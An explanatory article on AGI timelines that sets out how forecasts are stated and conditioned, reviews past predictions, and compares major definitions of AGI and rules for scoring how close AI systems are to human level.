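# Short AGI timelines and what "close" means when AGI is loosely defined

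## What an AGI timeline is and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad abilities at or above some human level. People differ on how broad the abilities must be and which humans set the level. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of thing, such as playing chess. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Strictly speaking, it is a probability distribution over possible dates, but most people who state a timeline give only a single year.

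Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked directly, he said that for him "we're there", according to ynet's Hebrew report, *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. In November, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability that AGI will arrive before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in the spring, the median forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

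These three are talking about different events. Legg gave a 50% chance to "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The institute asked its panel about an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a much higher bar, so the two forecasts could both be right. Brockman, whom Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, set no bar and called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Some of the disagreement goes beyond definitions, though. In September, Legg said it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

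### From a nanotechnology paper to a company goal

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives the same date. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories, or military production fully automated by advanced AI, would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Each side would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other, and older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable to new kinds of attack. He thought both technologies might arrive within the first few decades of the 21st century, so the term came with a loose timeline from the start.

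Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, did not know of Gubrud's paper when he adopted it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he recalls looking for a book title around 2002. He thought his working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less, and he and his co-editor used it as the title. Someone told him about Gubrud a few years later. Goertzel has also said that part of the term's appeal was that it echoed "general intelligence", which psychologists already used in research on IQ.

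The name appealed to people who felt that their field had given up on its original aim. In the 1990s, when AI funding and ambition were low, most researchers worked on specific problems where they could show results. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that anyone who talked then about building real thinking machines risked being thought "a nutcase". In a reply to a reader of his December 2009 blog post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew still left the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would take them for cranks. They did, however, have a yearly conference by then, which began in 2008.

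For this group the important word was "general". Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put to them in words. Goertzel regarded human level as "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher. Over time many speakers merged generality with performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, or something else such as consciousness.

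Companies then adopted the term as a goal. Legg brought it to DeepMind, where AGI is still the guiding ambition, according to the laboratory's current head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. OpenAI wrote AGI into its Charter, which METR dates to April 2018, and gave its own definition. That definition is based on economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind refers to the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI and Microsoft also made the arrival of AGI a trigger in a contract between them, but Brockman said the trigger was gone by the time of the Astra launch. Siegler says AGI has become a marketing term. That is harsh, but a company does have less reason to define AGI precisely when no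 contract depends on the term.

### What a single year leaves out

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on an online forum, points out that people often say "I have a two-year timeline" without specifying which feature of their probability distribution is two years away. It suggests that most people probably mean the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, because forecasting sites such as Metaculus and the main surveys of AI researchers use it. One reader replied that they usually mean the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to be earlier.

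Such figures can be far apart. For example, suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster has settled on one definition of AGI and assigns probabilities as follows.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 50% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 60% |
| 2047–2100 | 20% | 80% |
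| Never | 20% | – |

She can truthfully say that there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2031, that the most likely years are 2032 to 2036, at about 5% each, and that her median is the end of 2041. If one journalist printed only the earliest of these dates and another printed only the latest, they would seem to be describing two people who disagree by ten years.

The mean, or expected date, is harder to calculate. She would multiply each date by its probability and add up the results, but "never" has no date. If she treats it as infinitely far away, her 20% chance of "never" makes the mean infinite, as would even a 1% chance. The usual fix is to average over only the cases in which AGI arrives. For her that gives roughly the end of 2045, if arrivals spread evenly within each period, because the long stretch to 2100 raises the average. The median avoids the problem because it depends only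 on the order of the outcomes, and "never" comes last. A forecaster who thinks "never" is more likely than not has no median date, but she may still have a date by which she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving.

Legg found that these figures differed in his own forecast. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to quantify his beliefs more carefully, his mode was about 2025 and his expected value was 2028, with 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036. He explained that the probability he gave to the 2030s had raised the average, and that he had not grown more pessimistic. Fortune (2025) later described 2028 as his long-held "median forecast". With a distribution as narrow as Legg's, the mean and the median are probably within a year or so of each other, so using one term for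 the other makes little difference. In the invented example they are about seven years apart, even when both exclude "never".

Such a narrow range was a strong claim, and Carl Shulman, a reader of the blog, challenged it. He argued that to put 90% on a window of 18 years, Legg needed a good explanation of why other people with similar knowledge reached different conclusions. Shulman named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI closely, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably skewed. The exchange was about how wide the range should be, which a single year does not show. Two people can share a median of 2028 but differ greatly in how likely they think it is that AGI will not have arrived by 2040.

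Surveys can show the spread by asking for several dates. People at the 2009 AGI conference gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that an AI would pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses in text and tries to tell a machine from a person. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports median answers of 2020, 2040 and 2075. Someone who gave 2020 as the 10% date thought success by then was unlikely. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, more often than they picked the real people. By that standard, an AI passed the test well before the median 50% date. The respondents may have had a longer and harder test in mind, in which case Jones and Bergen's result does not show how accurate the forecasts were.

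Forecasters can also fix a date and give the probability that AGI arrives by then, as Legg does with his 65%. Readers can infer that his median is before 2028, but not how he distributes the remaining 35%, which might fall mostly in 2029 or stretch over decades.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Many timelines are conditional, most simply on AGI arriving at all or arriving before a set year. If the forecaster in the example is asked "when will AGI come, given that it comes before 2100?", she drops the 20% for "never" and rescales the rest. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, which her running total reaches during 2038. Her conditional median is about three years earlier than her unconditional one, although she has not changed her mind. The 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is conditional in the same way, so the same experts' unconditional median would be later if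 they give any weight to a century without AGI.

Other conditions concern what people do. When Legg restated his forecast in December 2011, he assumed that nothing crazy would happen, such as a nuclear war. Today the more pressing condition is that nobody slows the work down. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 if companies carry on at full speed, and a 20% chance if companies or governments slow the work down. If she thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. A colleague who agrees with her about the technology but thinks a slowdown is 75% likely gets 30%. They disagree about politics, so benchmark results won't resolve their disagreement.

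A forecast may assume that companies will develop AGI at full speed, but they may slow down. Fried notes that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing. According to CNA, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower release of the most advanced models, and Legg described the idea as "worth considering". A slowdown wouldn't make the forecast wrong, but readers could no longer use it to tell when to expect AGI.

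### Short timelines, and some old ones

A short timeline is one whose central estimate, normally the median, is less than five years away. As of December 2026, that means before December 2031. The forecaster in the table does not have a short timeline, even though she gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2031. Whether a timeline is short also depends on when someone makes the forecast. Legg's date of 2028 was 19 years away when he wrote his post and is now little more than a year away.

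Researchers were confidently predicting dates for human-level machines long before the term AGI existed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do every kind of human work by about 1985. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both were wrong, and by the early 1970s funders had begun to press researchers for useful applications instead. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that, whenever they were made, they tended strongly to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, as Simon's had.

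This record is a good reason to distrust confidence in any forecast. It is weaker evidence that today's forecasts are too early, because recent ones have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of short-term progress, which are easier to check than a date for AGI, with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to err on the optimistic side. By Todd's estimate, what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

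## The main definitions of AGI and the choices that separate them

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people over a range of tasks, so they can be written in the same general form. A system counts as AGI if it does at least as well as the person at the *q*-th percentile of some human population on at least a share *p* of the tasks in a set *T*, at a stated reliability and cost.

The same AI can count as AGI or not depending on which workers it is compared with, how many tasks it must beat them at, and how reliable it must be. For example, an AI tested on 100 kinds of office work might beat the median worker at 80 of them and the 90th-percentile worker at 45. It is AGI if the definition requires beating the median worker at more than half the tasks, but not if it requires beating the 90th-percentile worker at more than half, or the median worker at 90 or more. The AI might also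 do good work only half the time at 35 of the 80 tasks. If the definition requires 95% reliability, only the remaining 45 of the 80 count, and the AI fails even the easiest of these tests.

Few definitions of AGI are fully specified. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves out at least three things: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

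Definitions usually leave a lot out, as five examples show. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, as quoted by METR, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale of human percentiles called Levels of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a second DeepMind group, proposes a set of tests based on human psychology. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. According to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Holden Karnofsky defined the related term "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution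 did.

In the table, "open" marks a blank that the authors leave unfilled.

| Definition | Tasks (*T*) | Share (*p*) | Human level (*q* and population) | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work; whether physical work counts is open | "Most" | "Humans"; percentile and population open | Open | Open |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; exact list open | "Most"; exact share open | 50th percentile of adults who have the skill | Open | Open |
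| DeepMind's 2026 tests | Tests of ten mental faculties | All ten faculties; share of tasks within each open | 50th or 99th percentile of adults with a secondary education; no official pass mark | Open | Open |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | New tasks that nobody prepared the system for | Open | Human learning efficiency; which humans is open | Open | Counts prior knowledge and experience; money open |
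| Transformative AI | None | None | None; the test is the size of the change | None | Matters only through its effect on use |

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's definition addresses whether machines will be able to do people's jobs, which is what many people want to know about AGI. Morris and colleagues see two strengths in it: it ignores how a machine works, and economic value offers a possible measure.

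Readers nevertheless interpret its unspecified terms very differently. Morris and colleagues match it to a level that requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition for their own report but require only work "at or above human level". ARC Prize, which runs contests on Chollet's benchmarks, gives what it calls the consensus definition as a system that "can automate the majority of economically valuable work", with no comparison to human quality. An AI slightly better than the median worker at 51% of paid work would meet the loosest of these definitions but fall far short of the strictest.

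What counts as "most" work in OpenAI's definition also depends on when the work is valued. The price of a task often falls sharply once machines can do it cheaply, and people then move to work that machines can't yet do. If OpenAI weighted work by prices at the time of each assessment, AI could take over one occupation after another without ever reaching "most". Using weights from a fixed year would avoid this, but the definition doesn't specify a year.

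The main objection is that earning power is a poor measure of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have no well-defined economic value. They concede that economic measures capture some of this indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotionally intelligent people may run companies well. They also worry that nobody can observe a machine's economic value until it is deployed, so laws or public unease could delay AGI even when the technology is ready. This problem seems avoidable, because testers could give an AI tasks that people are paid to do and have experts mark the results. ARC Prize rejects economic definitions altogether, arguing that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data.

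### A ladder of percentiles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should:

- concern what a system can do, whatever the process behind it;
- combine generality with performance;
- cover cognitive tasks, including learning, without requiring physical ones;
- count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- rely on realistic tasks that people value;
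- mark stages along a path, with no single finishing line.

Their scale starts at "Emerging", for a system equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional", which they first called "Virtuoso", the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Each rank can be narrow, covering a clearly scoped set of tasks, or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, ranks as Exceptional but narrow. In September 2023 the group rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these models wrote short essays and simple code competently but fell short on most other tasks.

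The best argument for the ladder is that it lets people say which AGI they mean. Two Google researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued in 2023 that large language models were already AGI. Their claim fits the Emerging level, while Legg's older idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do fits the Competent level. Placing both on one scale makes it clear that they don't contradict each other.

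The Competent level is harder to reach than it sounds because Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. A test of English writing, for example, leaves out people who don't know English. If the tasks include reading X-rays, drafting contracts and translating Finnish, a Competent AGI must match the median radiologist, the median lawyer and the median Finnish translator, which no individual person can do. In *From AGI to ASI*, another DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that by AGI they mean this same Competent level, yet they describe it as the median performance of today's humans and "roughly as intelligent as a single human". The median person can't read an X-ray at all, so the two papers set rather different bars, even though Legg is an author of both.

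The ladder is also vague about breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a 2025 paper by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, replaces the narrow and general categories with graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels and criticise the ladder for treating generality as all or nothing. Morris and colleagues admit that they leave open what share of tasks a system must be able to do. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since people have gaps too. They also say that one can show a system is not AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, which means a critic needs only a few failures, however many tasks the system can do.

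### Ten faculties and a human baseline

DeepMind's framework of March 2026 partly fills the gaps. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (of speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give an AI many unpublished tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the AI outperforms in each faculty.

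A related proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also draws on psychological testing, but takes a well-educated adult as its standard.

Burnell and colleagues do not name a score at which a system becomes AGI. They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as able to match almost anyone in the sample. The first profile is the closest they come to a threshold for ordinary human-level AGI, but meeting it takes more than ordinary human ability. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would be above the median on all of them. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the share would be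 one in 11.

For specialised work, however, this baseline is much lower than the ladder's. An AI that reads X-rays slightly better than school leavers who have never studied radiology would score above the median of the 2026 sample but would be useless in a hospital.

The framework is useful because it can show where a machine falls short, with a human comparison for each weakness. Its main problem, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody yet knows how well the ten scores predict performance on real work. The tests were also incomplete at publication. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where the gaps were largest. If testers average the task scores within a faculty, high scores on some tasks can hide complete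 failure on others.

### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet thinks that all such lists of tasks measure the wrong thing. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because they must have learned the game with abilities that are useful for much else. We can't infer this about a machine, because its designers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing it into the machine or by training the machine on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. So no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

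Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Roughly, a system scores higher the further a task lies from anything it has met and the less built-in knowledge and practice it needed. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 minutes of play and the other after 10,000 hours. They would tie on a test of skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, Chollet's measure would score the first far higher.

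Defining AGI requires a threshold as well as a definition of intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) words this slightly differently, as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. In the general form, *T* becomes a set of tasks unknown in advance, and the definition compares how much experience the system and people need.

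This approach has merit because jobs change, and a machine that can learn new work is general in a way that a machine with a thousand fixed skills is not. Morris and colleagues accept this point insofar as they make the ability to learn a key prerequisite. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, includes the doubt that an idea as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though it is hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. A more practical objection is that a machine's effects depend on what it can do, regardless of how it gained its abilities. An accountant replaced by an AI loses her job even if the AI needed a million times more examples than she did to learn the work. Chollet allows for this, calling performance on a specific task a perfectly appropriate measure when doing that task, as specified, is all that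 anyone wants.

### Defining AI by its effects

Sarma and colleagues report that analysts often define transformative AI in measurable terms, as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. The term does not specify a list of tasks or a percentile of human performance. If the world economy normally grows by 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would mean 30% growth, and the economy would double in about two years and eight months instead of 23 years.

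For a government this may be the most useful definition, since it concerns the changes the government would have to deal with. It also avoids any argument about whether a machine is really intelligent. Several narrow systems could together be transformative even if none of them were AGI. A machine that met every other definition here would not count as transformative if its owner kept it in a laboratory, where it had no effect on the wider world.

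The drawback is that people can confirm a transformation only once it is under way. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a capability first exists, when people put it to wide use, and when society measurably changes. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

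### Which people, how many tasks and how much independence

Definitions based on human level set the standard anywhere from the typical person to the best expert. Legg's "minimal AGI" is near the bottom of this range. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at the top; forecasters use the term for an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The typical person is the better standard for whether a machine has general intelligence, because ordinary people are our only clear examples of it. Experts are the better standard for whether it can replace the people now doing specialised work, such as designing bridges, because employers don't hire typical people for those jobs.

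Whether a definition requires most tasks or all of them matters because tasks depend on one another. An AI that can do nine of a job's ten steps does 90% of the tasks but cannot do the job alone. However, if a definition requires every task, one odd failure is enough to disqualify a system. The definition of high-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, requires machines to do every task and to do so more cheaply than human workers.

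Of these definitions, only OpenAI's includes autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Sarma and colleagues list the Morris paper under "autonomous goal-pursuit", but a system can be a Competent AGI on that paper's ladder even if a person approves everything it does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues for separating autonomy from capability. In its example, developers can make an agent wait for instructions or let it act without a user, while keeping the same model, tools and environment, so the agent's autonomy is partly their decision.

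Autonomy also depends on ability, not just permission. Some systems would fail without supervision because they lose track of long tasks or don't notice their own mistakes, and removing the need for human approval wouldn't fix that. OpenAI is right to require "highly autonomous" systems if the phrase means able to work alone, since a system that needs constant correction can't replace a worker. But if it means allowed to work alone, a company could avoid meeting the definition indefinitely by keeping a human in charge.

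### Five hard cases

All five definitions exclude a pocket calculator, despite its superhuman arithmetic. Going by performance alone, a calculator should be Superhuman and narrow on the ladder by Morris and colleagues, alongside the chess program Stockfish. They instead put calculator software at Level 0, as "Narrow Non-AI". They must be judging it partly by how it works, although their first principle is to ignore that.

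Hardly anyone would call a person less intelligent because they cannot use their hands, so a definition that excludes them for that reason must be measuring something other than intelligence. But no individual outperforms humans at most paid work, whether or not they can use their hands. A hypothetical AI that is slightly better than the median professional at everything except tasks that need hands would isolate the missing ability.

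Whether an AI meets OpenAI's definition can depend on whether physical work counts. Suppose that 60% of all wages pay for non-physical work. An AI that outperforms people at all of it outperforms them at "most" economically valuable work, even if physical work counts. An AI that outperforms them at only 70% of it covers 42% of the total (0.7 × 60%), so it fails if physical work counts and passes if it doesn't. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robotics and still consider physical work economically valuable.

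Morris's group treats physical ability as something that adds to generality but isn't required for it. Burnell and colleagues are less clear, because they count control of a body or robot as part of generation, along with speech, text and computer use, but leave open how to combine these into one score. Robotics researchers ask for more. The highest of five levels in *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) is an all-purpose robot that can meet a wide range of people's daily needs.

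Someone with severe amnesia may reason and converse well but forget each conversation soon after it ends. An equivalent machine would do any task that fits into one session as well as a skilled adult, but retain nothing afterwards. Burnell and colleagues would find it below the human median in memory, and probably in learning, since they want AI systems to learn and keep new knowledge over time. Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills as a key prerequisite, but they don't say how long a skill must last. ARC Prize's short definition doesn't specify this either, so a machine that learns superbly within a session might qualify.

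Whether an AI system counts as AGI depends much on whether it can use external memory. A database can help an AI do more, as a diary can help a person with amnesia. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit this is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator.

**A group of specialised models.** Suppose a thousand models each do one job better than any person, and a program sends each request to the right one. OpenAI's definition seems to allow this, since it uses the word "systems" and covers only the work. Burnell and colleagues would test the group as a whole, and they note that the human brain has specialised parts too. Morris and colleagues would also look at what the group can do, provided it can learn new skills. They would class it as "General Non-AI" if people did the work behind the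 scenes, as on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Chollet's argument counts against the company, because the ability to learn belongs to its developers. They trained each model for a known job, and no model can do a new kind of job until they build one that can.

Genewein and colleagues face the same problem in defining superintelligence, which could consist of millions of AI copies working together. They avoid having to distinguish individuals from groups by setting the threshold at the performance of large groups of human experts.

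A system that does every job at a hundred times the human wage would be AGI on the ladder, since Morris and colleagues count potential, not deployment. It would also pass DeepMind's 2026 tests if its skill at every job carried over to them. It may or may not meet OpenAI's definition, depending on whether a worker who charges a hundred times as much as a human "outperforms" one. Such a system would transform very little, because almost nobody would hire it.

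The price might fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If computing were the only cost and that rate held, a system that started at 100 times the cost of a human worker would be as cheap as one after about three years and four months. At tenfold a year, the top of one range they cite for recent price falls, it would take two years. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology could therefore give dates two or three years apart because only one of them includes cost in the definition of AGI.

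The table compares these verdicts. In it, passing the 2026 tests means reaching the human median on all ten faculties.

| Case | OpenAI's Charter | Levels of AGI, "Competent" | DeepMind's 2026 tests | Chollet's learning efficiency | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No | No |
| Skilled AI without hands | Depends on how much valuable work needs hands | Yes | Depends on the weight of motor control | Yes, if it learns as efficiently as people | Depends on its effect |
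| Skilled AI without lasting memory | Depends on whether notes are enough for long jobs | Doubtful | No, unless stored notes count as memory | Depends on how long a skill must last | Depends on its effect |
| Company of specialised models | Yes | Yes, if it can learn new skills | Yes, if it passes as one system | No | Depends on its effect |
| Every job at 100 times the wage | Depends on whether cost counts | Yes | Probably | Depends on how it learned the jobs | No, until the price falls |

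Definitions can also lead to different conclusions about the same existing systems. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, checking it against several families of definition using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance alone, but failed under those based on graded levels, psychological testing or Chollet's learning efficiency. Under economic definitions the result was undecided, because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labour. The systems were the same throughout, so the different results came from the definitions. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and asks others to repeat the exercise. AI has also improved a good deal since those sources appeared, so the failures are weak evidence about the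 systems of late 2026.

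## Approaching human level and reaching it

People who call an AI "nearly human-level" are describing its distance from the threshold set by a definition of AGI, but few definitions explain how to measure that distance. Measuring it is hard because AI systems are better at some things than others. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes AI's capabilities as "very jagged", superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and many researchers call this jaggedness. Whether a jagged AI is close to human level depends on how people combine its abilities into an overall measure.

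### Ten abilities and several answers

Suppose testers score an AI on ten abilities, with 100 as the human standard for each. It gets 95 on eight and 10 on the other two.

Suppose an AI is tested on ten abilities, with human level set at 100, and scores 95 on eight of them and 10 on the other two. Its arithmetic mean is (8 × 95 + 2 × 10) / 10, or 78. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is about 61. Its minimum is 10. The testers could also count abilities instead of averaging them. In that case, 80% of the scores are above 90, but none has reached 100, so the AI is not yet at human level in any of the ten abilities.

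What counts as progress also depends on which of these rules is used. Suppose the developers can add either 5 points to each strong ability or 40 points to each weak one.

| Rule | Eight at 95, two at 10 | Strong abilities raised to 100 | Weak abilities raised to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 78 | 82 | 86 |
| Geometric mean | 61 | 63 | 84 |
| Minimum | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Share above 90 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
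| Share at 100 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Improving the strong abilities barely changes the averages, but it raises the share at human level from zero to 80%. Improving the weak ones greatly raises the geometric mean and the minimum, but doesn't change either count.

The best rule depends on how the abilities combine in use. If each ability is a separate job, an employer can give the AI the eight jobs it does well and keep people for the other two, so the low scores do little harm. But suppose one job has ten steps, each needing a different ability, and each score is the percentage chance of getting that step right. The AI then finishes the job only 0.7% of the time (0.95⁸ × 0.1²). An AI that scored 61 on everything, the geometric mean, would finish about as often, so the geometric mean suits abilities that depend on one another. An AI that scored 78 on everything, the arithmetic mean, would finish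 8% of the time, so the arithmetic mean makes the jagged AI look far more useful for this job than it is.

OpenAI's Charter sets a definition that depends on the share of tasks an AI does well, so an AI could meet it by outperforming people at "most" valuable work while being hopeless at the rest. The Levels of AGI scale also depends on a share of tasks, but a much higher one. High-level machine intelligence depends on the AI's weakest ability, because it requires every task. Beating the human median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties depends on the weakest ability too. Transformative AI depends more on the strongest ability, because an AI that was brilliant at scientific research might change the world however badly it did everything else.

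If no score can go above 100, an AI with a mean of 100 must score 100 on everything, so its geometric mean and minimum are also 100. All three measures therefore reach 100 at the same time, but before then they can differ on how far the AI has to go. Two people who share an exact definition of AGI can therefore still disagree about whether it is close.

### The score that put GPT-5 at 57%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the distance to AGI. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability counts for up to 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4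 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
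| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities, and GPT-5 on only one, storing new long-term memories. Testers check this ability with questions such as what the main conflict was in a film they showed the AI last weekend. GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of other abilities, which the table doesn't show because each of its ten scores is a sum. It got no points for visual reasoning, for working out an unstated rule from feedback or for avoiding hallucinations (confident false answers).

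The choice of rule changes the forecast as well as the score. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the total rose 30 points in 29 months. If it kept rising at that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and AGI would arrive in early 2029. If AI is scored by its weakest ability instead, it made no progress over that period, so the same method gives no date. Two data points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they illustrate how much the result can depend on the rule.

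Several critics objected to the averaging. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointed out that an AI that scored 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would still get nine points towards AGI for its speed. He doubted that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything from one session to the next.

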